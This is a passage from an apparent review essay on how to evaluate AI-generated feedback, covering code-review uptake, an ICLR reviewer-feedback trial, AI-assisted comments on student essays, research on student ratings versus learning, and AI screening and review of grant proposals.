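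All this changes what uptake measures. Suppose an assistant drafts twenty comments, the reviewer posts six, and the author acts on five. Uptake is 83% of the comments posted and 25% of the comments drafted. The 83% figure is the right one for judging the reviewer and the assistant together, and the 25% figure is closer to a measure of the assistant alone. Neither figure shows whether the reviewer deleted the most important comment along with the other thirteen. The author is probably also more likely to act on a comment, whatever it says, because a respected colleague has endorsed it.

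Comparisons between people and AI get harder too. Sun and colleagues identified human comments by the account that posted them and excluded accounts with "bot" in the name, so a comment that an AI drafted and a person posted would count as human. That was probably uncommon in the projects they studied, but in a company like the one Newman and colleagues surveyed, such comments could make up a large share of those counted as human.

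### A trial with a control group

The code-review studies also have no control group, so a developer who fixes a fault an hour after an AI comment might have fixed it without the comment.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) included a control group in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, a study of an AI assistant that criticised reviewers' own reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference. The recipients were therefore the reviewers. The assistant looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, and it privately sent suggestions that reviewers could ignore. The researchers randomly chose which of 44,831 reviews were eligible for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviews that received it, 26.6% later changed by more than a few characters, compared with 9.4% in the control group. So roughly a third of the updates would probably have happened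 without the assistant. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for code review.

The trial also shows how much the uptake rate depends on what is counted, so a company could truthfully advertise any of three figures. About 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, and reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions overall. The average reviewer who made an update adopted 69% of the suggestions they received.

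Two AI researchers then compared original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version in 89 of 100 pairs. But Thakkar and colleagues drew the pairs only from reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% does not apply to every updated review, let alone every review that received feedback.

Updated reviews were also 80 words longer on average. At the rate Goldberg and colleagues found with their padded reviews, that would add only about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The reviews in the comparison may have grown more than average, since the reviewers who wrote them had adopted so many suggestions. Even so, length alone probably doesn't explain such a lopsided preference.

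A harder question is what the raters were preferring. The test concerned whether reviews had become clearer, more specific and easier to act on, not whether their criticisms were right. Three of the updates that Thakkar and colleagues print as examples all count as adopted suggestions, but they differ a great deal:

- A reviewer had objected to a strong mathematical assumption. After the assistant asked why it was a problem, the reviewer cited earlier work that manages without it and explained what the authors could do.
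- A reviewer had complained that the paper tested only one kind of task. The reviewer pasted in the two questions that the assistant had offered as examples, word for word.
- A reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The assistant pointed out that the paper appeared to report this in a table. The reviewer then asked about a newer Llama model and a particular dataset.

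The first update is clearly an improvement. The second gives the authors something more definite to answer, but the assistant did the thinking. For the third, only someone who knows the paper could tell whether the reviewer had a good reason to want the newer model or had dropped a question the paper already answered and made a new demand instead.

Assigning the assistant to a review made authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' answers to those replies 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which is plausible, but longer replies could also mean that authors had more demands to deal with.

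### Acting on feedback without valuing it

Thakkar and colleagues take the updates as a sign that many reviewers found the feedback helpful. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, survey respondents rated the feedback 4.24 on average for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive. Neither figure differs reliably from neutral. They were slightly more positive about its relevance, at 4.51, and about using such a tool again, at 4.49.

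Yet 56.9% of them had revised their reviews. One interviewee did not think the feedback was very useful, but still added two or three sentences because of it, lengthening a review from about 200 words to 250. Another reviewer had changed some of the language but none of the decisions. Several thought their job was to judge the research and considered advice on wording irrelevant. Chen and colleagues call this a paradox, since the reviewers admitted that their reviews had improved and still didn't find the tool particularly helpful. It may be less puzzling than that, because people often make a small change when doing so is easier than deciding whether it is needed.

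We can't tell from the survey how common this was. Its respondents were volunteers and were about twice as likely to have revised as the reviewers in the trial, so they were probably more interested in the feedback than most. As with programmers, more experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. Some who made none said the suggestions were generic or repeated what they had already written, and one cited laziness.

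Uptake can understate or overstate satisfaction. A programmer may appreciate a correct comment but have no time to act on it, and a reviewer may follow a suggestion despite having a low opinion of it.

### Having experts judge accepted and rejected comments

An evaluator can find out what uptake indicates about a particular assistant by having outside experts judge a sample of its comments. The sample must include comments that recipients rejected or never answered, because the experts can't tell what recipients missed from accepted comments alone.

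1. Sort the assistant's comments into accepted, rejected and unanswered. If a human reviewer deleted some drafts before posting, put those in a fourth group.
2. Draw the same number at random from each group.
3. Show each comment to an expert together with the code as it stood at the time, but hide the author's response and any later edits. The expert decides whether the comment is correct and, if so, whether it is important.
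4. Show the expert the author's reply, if there is one, and allow a change of verdict. Keep both verdicts.
5. Have a second expert judge some of the same comments, to see how far the experts agree.

The fourth step matters because developers often know things the experts don't. An expert might well agree with CodeRabbit about the endless loop until the developer explains what the server does. Showing experts the developer's reply from the start would be simpler, but a confident refusal could sway an expert who would otherwise have noticed the comment was right.

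Suppose an assistant made 1,000 comments last month, and the experts judged 100 from each of three groups (the numbers are invented):

| What the author did | All comments | Correct, out of 100 judged | Correct and important, out of 100 judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 80 | 15 |
| Rejected | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Did not respond | 500 | 60 | 12 |

The evaluator has to scale each row up to the size of its group. That gives 240 correct comments among those accepted, 80 among those rejected and 300 among those unanswered, for a total of 620. The assistant's precision is therefore 62%, although its uptake is only 30%. Authors also followed about 60 wrong comments, and someone should review these before the code causes problems.

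Of an estimated 125 important comments, developers acted on 45 (36%), rejected 20 and never answered 60. In this case the company might gain more by getting developers to read the comments than by improving the assistant. If developers had instead rejected most of the important comments, the assistant would need to explain its comments better, or developers would need to take them more seriously.

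The estimates are rough. If 12 comments in a sample of 100 are important, the full group of 500 unanswered comments could plausibly contain anywhere from about 35 to 100 important ones, so an evaluator who cares most about serious faults should judge more comments from that group. The experts will also see only the faults that the assistant mentioned, so the evaluator still has to plant errors in the code to learn what it overlooked.

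## Measuring whether students' work improves

Evaluators can test feedback on essays more rigorously than code reviews, because students usually revise their essays and a teacher can examine the students later. An evaluator can check whether the student likes the feedback, whether the next draft is better, and whether the student has learned anything. These results can differ, since a student may enjoy praise that changes nothing, or improve a draft by following a correction without understanding it.

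### AI suggestions for teaching assistants

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured revision and learning in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The 354 students each had two essays to write. For each essay, they submitted a first draft, received comments from one of 11 teaching assistants (TAs), and submitted a final draft. They submitted 1,366 drafts in total, and the researchers count each draft as an essay. A random group of the TAs got AI suggestions for the first assignment while the others worked without them, and the groups swapped for the second.

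The suggestions came from a program called FeedbackWriter, which works through the course's rubric, a list of points the essay should make. For each point, the language model GPT-4o picks out the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay makes the point correctly, and drafts a comment. If the point is missing, the comment is a hint, such as a question about who bears the burden of a tax. The TA can use the comment, edit it, take one from an archive of earlier terms' comments, or write a new one. Students see only comments the TA has approved. TAs working without AI had the same rubric and archive.

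| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Average gain between drafts | 23 points | 17 points |
| Average length of feedback | 286 words | 157 words |
| Average score, later test | 59% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues estimate that the AI suggestions raised final draft scores by 5 percentage points, or about two rubric points, after adjusting for the first draft and for differences between assignments, students and TAs. They report an effect size of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile.

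The later test was an optional quiz on the same economics, held the day after the final draft was due. Its graders did not know which students had received AI-assisted feedback. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. The raw averages were 59% for the AI group and 56% for the control group, but more of the control group's results came from the second quiz, where scores were about 35 points lower than on the first. That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about three points.

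Their analysis of the quiz has a flaw, although it probably doesn't matter much here. It adjusts for the quality of the final draft, so if AI suggestions help students learn by helping them write a better draft, the adjustment removes the benefit the researchers are looking for. We can roughly add it back using their estimates. The suggestions raised final drafts by 5 points, and each extra point on the final draft was associated with 0.09 extra points on the quiz, which comes to 0.45 points. The adjusted difference was 0.7 points against AI, so the total is about a quarter of a point against AI, which is practically zero.

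### How far to trust the better drafts

GPT-4o scored the drafts, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. Lu and colleagues chose it because the TAs' own grades were inconsistent, and they checked it against an expert, who judged 2,100 rubric points in 60 essays and agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of them. Although students, not the AI, wrote the essays, as Lu and colleagues point out, a student who follows GPT-4o's suggestions is revising to fit the way GPT-4o applies the rubric, and might gain marks from GPT-4o that a human grader would not give. Having people grade a sample of final drafts from both groups, without knowing which group each draft came from, would show whether this happened.

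The researchers randomly assigned 11 TAs with their classes, not 354 individual students, which is a weakness similar to the one in the reading-programme paper. Every TA worked both with and without AI, and the analysis allows for some TAs being better than others, which deals with part of the problem. But the study doesn't fully allow for one class happening to do well on one assignment. With only 11 classes, the improvement is less certain than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

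The students with AI-assisted feedback also received more of it. On first drafts, TAs using FeedbackWriter gave about 10.5 comments per essay for the first assignment and 15.1 for the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without it. TAs spent about as long on each essay with the tool as without it. The extra comments may have improved the drafts simply by covering more of the rubric. That is a real benefit, unlike the higher ratings people give to padding, but it doesn't show that each AI comment was better than a TA's.

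TAs approved every comment, so the trial provides little evidence about AI feedback that goes straight to students. About half of the comments they sent came from AI suggestions and another fifth from the archive, and they edited 806 comments after inserting them. They also overruled 11.3% of the AI's judgments about whether an essay had met a rubric point. Without the TAs, students would have received the mistaken judgments too. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

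The TAs liked the system, and one dreaded working without it in the next round. But Lu and colleagues didn't survey or interview the students, so we can't tell from the trial whether the students who were happiest with their feedback revised more or learned more.

### A better draft without learning

One rubric point in the Michigan course required students to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", meaning that people can drink one instead of the other. A student wrote only "substitutes". The TA used an AI comment and added a question asking what kind of substitutes they were. A student who receives this comment can look up the phrase, add two words, and get the mark without being able to recognise substitutes in consumption in another market.

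Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each concept to produce a measurable gain. This is plausible, and if so, the feedback might still help over a whole year. The quiz may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a small benefit. Students with better final drafts scored higher on the quiz, even after adjusting for their first drafts. But some students work harder on both the revision and the quiz, so this is weak evidence that improving a draft teaches anything.

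Students may also use AI feedback mainly to make changes that a rubric rewards. Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, followed ten graduate students who received comments from an AI and from classmates. The students relied on the AI to match the rubric and make surface edits, and on their classmates to develop ideas. Ten students are too few to generalise from, but an evaluator who scores drafts only by rubric would miss much of what the classmates contributed.

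A fairer test of learning is a new piece of work that the student does without help. The Michigan trial happened to include one. When students wrote the first draft of their second essay, some had received AI-assisted comments on their first essay and the others had not. If those comments taught anything that carries over to a new problem, the students who received them should have written better first drafts of the second essay than the others did. This comparison would need only the scores that GPT-4o had already given.

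### Students' opinions alongside other evidence

In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both learning and satisfaction. They recruited 197 students online to practise short questions about designing teaching materials. One group received feedback from a GPT-5 system that responded to each student's answer, displayed a relevant lecture slide and offered a spoken explanation. The other received fixed text that experienced teachers had written. Everyone took the same test before and after the practice.

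Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. But students were more satisfied with the AI feedback (4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.19) and found it more specific (4.28, compared with 3.78). They also reported less mental effort with it (6.17 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.22). They rated the two kinds of feedback about equally correct.

"Equivalent" is too strong a word for the learning result, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The study also had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from seeing the test questions twice. And students who resubmitted an answer got the same text from the teachers each time, which is a weak version of human feedback. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that the AI group was getting better teaching, which the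 test results didn't clearly show.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* reports a trial that gave TAs AI drafts for their comments on machine-learning homework. Students rated the usefulness of the comments almost the same with AI drafts (3.48 out of 5) as without (3.47). Three experts, however, tended to favour the AI-assisted comments when they compared 105 pairs without knowing which had involved AI. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the unassisted one in 4, and had no preference in 36. The researchers describe expert-rated quality as maintained, but these results are more favourable to AI than that.

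The experts saw two comments side by side, while students rated each comment alone, so the results don't establish that the experts noticed something the students missed. Small differences are much easier to notice side by side, and 55 of the experts' 65 preferences for AI were mild. Showing students pairs of comments too would show whether they judge differently from the experts. The experts usually said that the AI-assisted comment was more specific, which could matter to a student trying to find a mistake, but the trial didn't test whether the more specific comments helped anyone learn.

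A longer study at Tallinn University, *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026), analysed 2,988 short appraisals by 283 first-year students. Each week, students wrote an essay about a lecture, gave it to a chatbot with a standard prompt, and commented on whether the feedback was useful. A language model classified students as finding the feedback helpful in 57% of the appraisals, mixed in 34% and unhelpful in 9%. The share of appraisals that described usable suggestions fell from 67% for the first essay to 43% for the thirteenth. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% in the twelfth week.

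The fall may mean that students became better judges of feedback, or only that they were tired of the exercise or unhappy with the course. Karjus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, a single survey in the first week would have produced more favorable results.

In one study, students who found the feedback helpful did not reflect more deeply in their next essay. This is weak evidence that satisfaction doesn't predict improvement, because the study could hardly have detected a link if there was one. Reflection was rated on four levels, and 94% of the essays were at the same level. Students could also get full marks without reflecting deeply, and they never had to revise an essay.

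A worse problem is that AI may have written many of the essays. A program for detecting AI-written text classified 28% of them as probably AI-written and another 12% as mixed. The share classified as probably AI-written rose from 8.5% for the first essay to 40.3% for the last. The program doesn't officially support Estonian, but it correctly sorted the 25 human texts and 25 AI texts the researchers tested it on. If the estimates are even roughly right, many of these appraisals were of feedback on text the students hadn't written. An evaluator who wants to use later essays as evidence of learning should have students write at least some of them in class.

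### When students don't know who wrote the feedback

Most of these students knew that AI was involved, and that knowledge can affect ratings. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by showing students in three courses three unlabelled pieces of feedback on their own work. One came from a TA or the instructor, one from GPT-4, and one from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that can run on a laptop.

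| Course | Students who answered | Preferred Llama | Preferred GPT-4 | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computer science | 176 | 54.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems | 80 | 61.3% | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| Writing about AI | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Students in the two large courses clearly preferred the AI feedback, but many could not identify it. In the introductory course, 65% thought GPT-4's comments came from a human, and 29% thought the TA's came from AI. Some students in that course said they made their choice because the feedback was detailed or there was a lot of it, so length bias may have helped the AI. The weakest model also won, which is a little suspicious. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the students' favourite comments were correct or led to better work.

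The result from the writing course is harder to interpret. All seven students preferred the instructor's feedback, but all seven also recognised it as human, so they weren't judging blind. The instructor had also put considerable time into personal comments. Their preference could reflect better feedback, loyalty to a teacher they knew, or both.

Other blind comparisons favoured human feedback. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which students who didn't know the source rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing but less than 20% of instructors' comments. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) found that an instructor's feedback on a programming task improved students' scores more than AI feedback did. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), who review such studies in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, report that these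 students had not been told the source and also found the instructor's feedback more useful. Students' opinions of feedback therefore sometimes match how much it improves their work.

Students tend to think less of AI feedback once they know an AI wrote it. *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) had students evaluate feedback before and after learning whether a human or an AI had written it. Their ratings of the AI feedback fell once they knew, although the text was the same. Students who had guessed the source wrongly tended to rate the AI feedback higher than those who had guessed correctly. Vu and colleagues report that in a later study, *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), the fall particularly affected how genuine the feedback seemed. According to EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, many students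 in the first study objected that the AI did not know them as people.

Random labels are a cleaner test, because nobody sees the same feedback twice under different names. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) describes such an experiment with AI-written messages, in which 73% preferred the one labelled as coming from a teacher. But labels don't always have a clear effect. Vu and colleagues had 27 programming students chat with two tutors, one supposedly human and one supposedly AI, though the same person answered as both. Students rated the supposed human somewhat higher for personal connection and enjoyment, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some were more anxious about making mistakes in front of a human.

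Labelling feedback as human or AI may affect people's effort as well as their ratings. In Morris and Maes's *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), 148 adults took an online tutorial in making pictures with code. All the feedback came from the same language model, but the researchers told some participants that a human teaching assistant had written it. Participants who believed this worked 28% longer than those who had waited just as long for feedback labelled as AI. The two groups' helpfulness ratings, 4.44 and 4.21 out of 5, were not significantly different, so the ratings alone would not have shown the extra effort.

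The comparison is less reliable than it looks because Morris and Maes excluded 23 of the 50 people in the human-label group for not believing the label. They kept everyone in the AI-label group, including people who would have been just as suspicious of a human label. Trusting people may spend longer on tutorials regardless of the label. The people who disbelieved the human label wrote less complex code than those who had been told truthfully about the AI, which is a reason for teachers to be cautious about sending out AI comments under their own names.

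An evaluator comparing the quality of two kinds of feedback should hide the source from students, but one predicting how students will respond in an actual course should label the feedback as the course would. If the feedback does well when its source is hidden and poorly when it is labelled, that would suggest that the feedback is fine but students don't trust it.

### Whether students can tell when they are learning

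Universities faced the same problem long before AI feedback, because they often judge teachers by students' course ratings. Scott Carrell and James West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) studied this at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses and gives everyone on a course the same exams. Students then take more advanced compulsory courses, where their results show how much of the earlier material they have retained.

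Professors whose students did well in the current course tended to get good ratings, but those students tended to do worse in later courses than other professors' students. One possible reason is that some professors prepared students closely for the exam, which pleased the students and raised their marks but left them with a weaker understanding. Similarly, a comment on a student's work can help them meet one rubric point without teaching them anything they can use elsewhere. The evidence comes from one unusual institution, but students were randomly assigned to professors, which makes it much stronger than an ordinary comparison of popular and unpopular professors.

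In a 2017 meta-analysis, Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez reviewed studies of courses in which different teachers taught separate sections and all students took the same exam. An influential 1981 review by Peter Cohen had found an average correlation of 0.43 between the ratings teachers received and their students' achievement. Uttl and his colleagues argued that small studies and a tendency to publish positive results had inflated this figure. The large studies showed little or no correlation, and the 2017 paper's updated analysis found no significant correlation.

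*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, a 2019 paper by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, suggests why students might misjudge how much they have learned. Physics students at Harvard either listened to a polished lecture or worked through the same material in small groups before seeing the solutions. The students who worked through the problems scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. The researchers think students took the effort and confusion as signs of poor learning, while the lecture made everything seem clear.

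The same thing could easily happen with feedback. A hint makes the student do some work, while a corrected sentence can go straight into the essay. If students mistake ease for learning, they may rate the correction higher even when the hint teaches them more. Zhao and colleagues' students found the AI feedback easier and more satisfying but didn't clearly learn more from it. That fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since the AI feedback may have spared them effort that unclear text would have wasted.

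Defenders of student ratings have some good replies. Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche argued in 1997 that good questionnaires measure several distinct aspects of teaching, that class averages are stable, and that ratings agree reasonably well with other kinds of evidence. They considered one exam too narrow a standard for good teaching. Angela Linse, in a 2017 guide to using the ratings, points out that they record students' perceptions and were never meant to measure learning. A university that uses them to measure learning is misusing them, but that is no reason to stop asking students about their experience.

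Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students' attitudes improved when an instructor explained early in the course why active work can feel less productive than it is. A short explanation of why an assistant gives hints might likewise make students' ratings of it more useful.

These replies justify asking students specific questions about things they can observe. Students know whether a comment arrived in time to be useful, whether they understood it, and often whether it misread their essay. In Tallinn, the rise in complaints about misreading was some of the most useful information. But a question like "How much did you learn from this feedback?" is still no substitute for a test, and a high average answer is weak evidence of an AI assistant's value as a teacher.

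### Measuring all three in one course

A course could repeat the Michigan trial with a few changes. It would randomly assign individual students, rather than whole classes, to one of three kinds of feedback: comments from an AI alone, from a TA assisted by AI, or from a TA alone. Right after reading the comments, students would rate their satisfaction and say whether any comment was wrong or unclear. Teachers who didn't know which kind of feedback each student had received would grade both drafts. Three or four weeks later, every student would write a short answer to a new problem in class, without AI or notes.

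The researchers should then compare individual students as well as group averages. If students in the AI-only group rate their feedback 0.4 points higher than the others do but perform equally well on the later problem, the AI feedback is more popular but no better for learning. Ratings could still indicate which students within each group learned more. If students who gave their feedback a 5 did better on the later problem than classmates in the same group with the same earlier marks who gave a 3, ratings would carry some information about learning. If they did no better, the course would have to keep testing students to find out whether its feedback works.

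## Judging feedback on grant proposals

Feedback on grant proposals is harder to evaluate than feedback on essays because there is rarely anything to test afterwards. A proposal describes work that could take three years, its value may not be clear for several more, and most applicants never get the money to do it. Experts' opinions are an unreliable substitute. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers' scores was about 0.2, which means one reviewer's scores account for only about 4% of the variation in another's.

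### What this does to each method

Outcomes are especially hard to use for judging feedback on grant proposals, because a funder sees results only from the projects it funds. If an assistant wrongly advises against a project, usually nobody will find out. The results of funded projects can mislead too. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable vaccine idea that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Feedback that praised the proposal would look wrong, although it may have been right.

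Applicants' ratings are especially prone to outcome bias because so many applicants are rejected. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, funds about one in twenty applications to its main biomedical programme. An evaluator who surveyed those applicants after the decision would hear mostly from disappointed people. Measuring whether applicants act on the comments doesn't help much either if the comments arrive with a final rejection, since the applicant may have nothing left to revise.

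Planted errors can still test whether an assistant catches contradictions within a proposal, such as a budget with no money for the staff the plan requires, but they can't show whether an idea deserves funding. Item-level ratings have a similar limit, because experts can more easily check whether a comment describes the budget correctly than agree on how much the budget matters.

The people whom a project would help are even harder to consult, because they seldom know that anyone proposed it. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two researchers. One wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers and has no dataset. The other wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels always do so, the lack of past research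 on the first language will keep it poorly studied. An AI comment that the first proposal lacks data would be correct, and experts and the programme officer might well approve of it, but the speakers of that language would still lose out.

### How la Caixa screens proposals

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how la Caixa uses AI to remove weak applications before peer review. Foundation staff and the contractors who worked on the system wrote the paper.

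| Step | Who may be satisfied | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The foundation trains three language models on past proposals and their peer-review scores | The foundation, if the past scores were sound | Applicants whose work differs from what past reviewers liked |
| 2. Each model sorts every new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class, and the system flags a proposal only if all three choose the bottom class | Applicants who go straight to peer review | Applicants with a good but unusual project |
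| 3. Two experienced reviewers look briefly at each flagged proposal, and either can send it on to peer review | Applicants they rescue | Applicants whom both reject after a quick look |
| 4. About 200 peer reviewers score the remaining proposals, and about 80 teams get an interview | Peer reviewers, who read fewer weak proposals | Nobody new, although most applicants still lose |
| 5. The removed applicants are out of the competition, with no way to appeal or resubmit as of 2024 | The foundation, which saves time | The applicants, and patients whom a wrongly removed project would have helped |

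These models are small classifiers that can only sort proposals, so they don't write comments. To explain a result, the foundation runs them again on single sections, and on the full text with one section removed. This can show that the ethics section lowers a proposal's score, but not what is wrong with that section. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider poor explanations the system's main limitation.

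They give figures for the first two rounds below. The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes a *Nature* report.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Rescued by a reviewer | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2022, the foundation ran the screening alongside its usual process and still sent every proposal to peer review, so this is the only one of these rounds that shows what happened to the proposals the screening would have removed. One of those 86 proposals won funding. At la Caixa's usual success rate, 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners, so the screening did better than chance, but it would have denied one successful team its grant.

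Both human reviewers had agreed to discard that proposal. They also dismissed another future winner, which was among 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in with the flagged ones. In real use, this unflagged proposal would have gone straight to peer review. Both projects were very different from those that usually succeed. The flagged one had also divided its peer reviewers, some of whom thought its impact would be too local.

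At a workshop afterwards, the reviewers who had checked the flagged proposals worried that knowing about the flag would bias them. The foundation answered that without knowing, they would have to do a full review each time. It urged them to rescue any doubtful proposal, since an unnecessary peer review does much less harm than losing a project. Many reviewers also doubted that the screening saved enough work, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed it. An evaluator who surveyed only the peer reviewers in step 4 might have heard few of these objections.

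Once the screening went live, the foundation could no longer detect this kind of mistake, because removed proposals get no peer review. It also planned to use them as examples of weak proposals when retraining the models, so one wrongful removal could make the next more likely. The foundation could keep checking for mistakes by sending a small random sample of removed proposals to peer review, without telling the reviewers which ones had been removed.

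### Planted faults in real proposals

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested AI systems that do write comments. They obtained six real proposals from a university's computer science department. The applicants had written them for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

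The researchers devised 42 ways to introduce a fault and had three AI systems review the altered proposals. One system read the whole proposal at once, and another reviewed it a few sections at a time. The third combined the opinions of five AI characters, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods. Three other language models then decided by majority vote whether each review had criticised the planted fault or an obvious consequence of it. Overall, the systems found 21.2% of the faults. In the table, a partial identification counts as half.

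| Type of fault | Example | All systems | Section-by-section system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The funding call asks for something the proposal doesn't offer | 41% | 53% |
| Funding | An inflated budget | 33% | 39% |
| Timeline | Too little time for the work | 21% | 27% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners in place of important ones | 15% | 32% |
| Competency | A key team member is missing | 10% | 13% |
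| Clarity | Unexplained abbreviations, vague methods | 6% | 15% |

The alignment figure is the least informative about proposals, because the researchers made the changes for that test to the funding call rather than to the proposals. They suspect that the model had been trained on many such calls and detected unusual ones.

None of the systems ever flagged the altered abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues think the model infers the meaning of unclear terms from context and so doesn't flag them as a problem. The team consulted experienced EPSRC reviewers, who complained several times about unexplained abbreviations, so an applicant who relied on these systems would miss a fault that annoys the people who decide on proposals. All three systems used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that could run offline to keep the proposals confidential. The best current models would probably find many more of the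 faults.

Two of the proposals came with their original expert reviews. Experienced UKRI reviewers rated 302 claims from human reviews and 198 from AI reviews, one section of a proposal at a time. They judged whether each claim was valid, how far they agreed with it, and how much it should affect the score.

They considered most of the AI's claims valid but accepted its praise more readily than its criticism. Their agreement with a claim correlated with how favourable it was, at 0.26 for human claims and between 0.43 and 0.73 for the three AI systems. On ethics, the AI raised specific concerns about data protection and environmental sustainability, where human reviewers usually just confirmed that the arrangements were adequate. Thorne and colleagues conclude that the AI concentrated on compliance, while the experienced reviewers judged whether a project deserved public money.

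The UKRI reviewers also tended to agree more with the system with five characters than with the section-by-section system, which found the most planted faults. The section-by-section system found 29% of the faults, and 48% of its claims were critical. The five-character system found 17%, and only 22% of its claims were critical. An evaluator who relied on expert agreement could easily have chosen the system that missed more. The reviewers may have been right that many of the extra criticisms didn't matter. But they worked at the same university as the applicants, which could have made them kinder, and they rated claims about only two proposals.

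The experts did agree well about individual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.78 on whether they accepted a claim and 0.68 on how much it mattered. This suggests that experts can judge a comment on a proposal more consistently than the proposal itself, although the figures aren't directly comparable with a correlation of 0.2 between overall scores.

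### Agreement with expert scores

Thelwall and colleagues had AI models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and compared the scores with those of the original reviewers and panel members. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, read only two sections of each application. The researchers averaged its scores over ten attempts and found these rank correlations:

| | Reviewers | Panel members |
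|---|---|---|
| The AI with one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, so their 0.38 partly reflects shared information. The reviewers are the fairer comparison for the AI, which does almost as well as they do.

But that is a low standard. If scores mix shared quality with personal opinion, as in Cortes and Lawrence's model, and two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, even a perfect judge of the shared quality would give scores that correlate with either reviewer's at only √0.24, or about 0.49. An AI reviewer whose correlation was far higher would probably be matching one person's tastes. The AI's 0.19 is about 40% of that maximum, which is better than 0.19 alone suggests but still far from perfect. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that if someone used the model to pick the better of two proposals,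 the choice would match the experts' average scores 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found similarly weak agreement on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation with expert scores, 0.33, came from a model given only the titles and summaries. They call such scores "pattern-based guesses". A system that can match experts this well without reading the research plan may offer the applicant no useful feedback on it.

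Experts can also share a prejudice. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold reported in 1997 that women who submitted the Swedish applications had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores from the experts. An AI that agreed perfectly with those experts would have reproduced the disparity.

### Reviewers who helped to build the tool

Evaluators can also ask reviewers what they think of an AI tool, but the answer depends on which reviewers they ask. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, introduced GPT-4o into two Portuguese programmes, neither of which funds research. One repays people for energy improvements to their homes, and the AI compared about 80,000 applications with the attached invoices and other documents.

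Reviewers who had helped develop this tool were very appreciative. Those who started using it later had mixed opinions. Many of the experienced ones found it highly useful and estimated that it saved them up to 40% of their time. Others struggled to use it or stopped trusting it after it made errors, usually minor ones. Measured productivity rose by about 20%, so some of the enthusiasts may have overestimated the benefit, unless they gained more than their colleagues.

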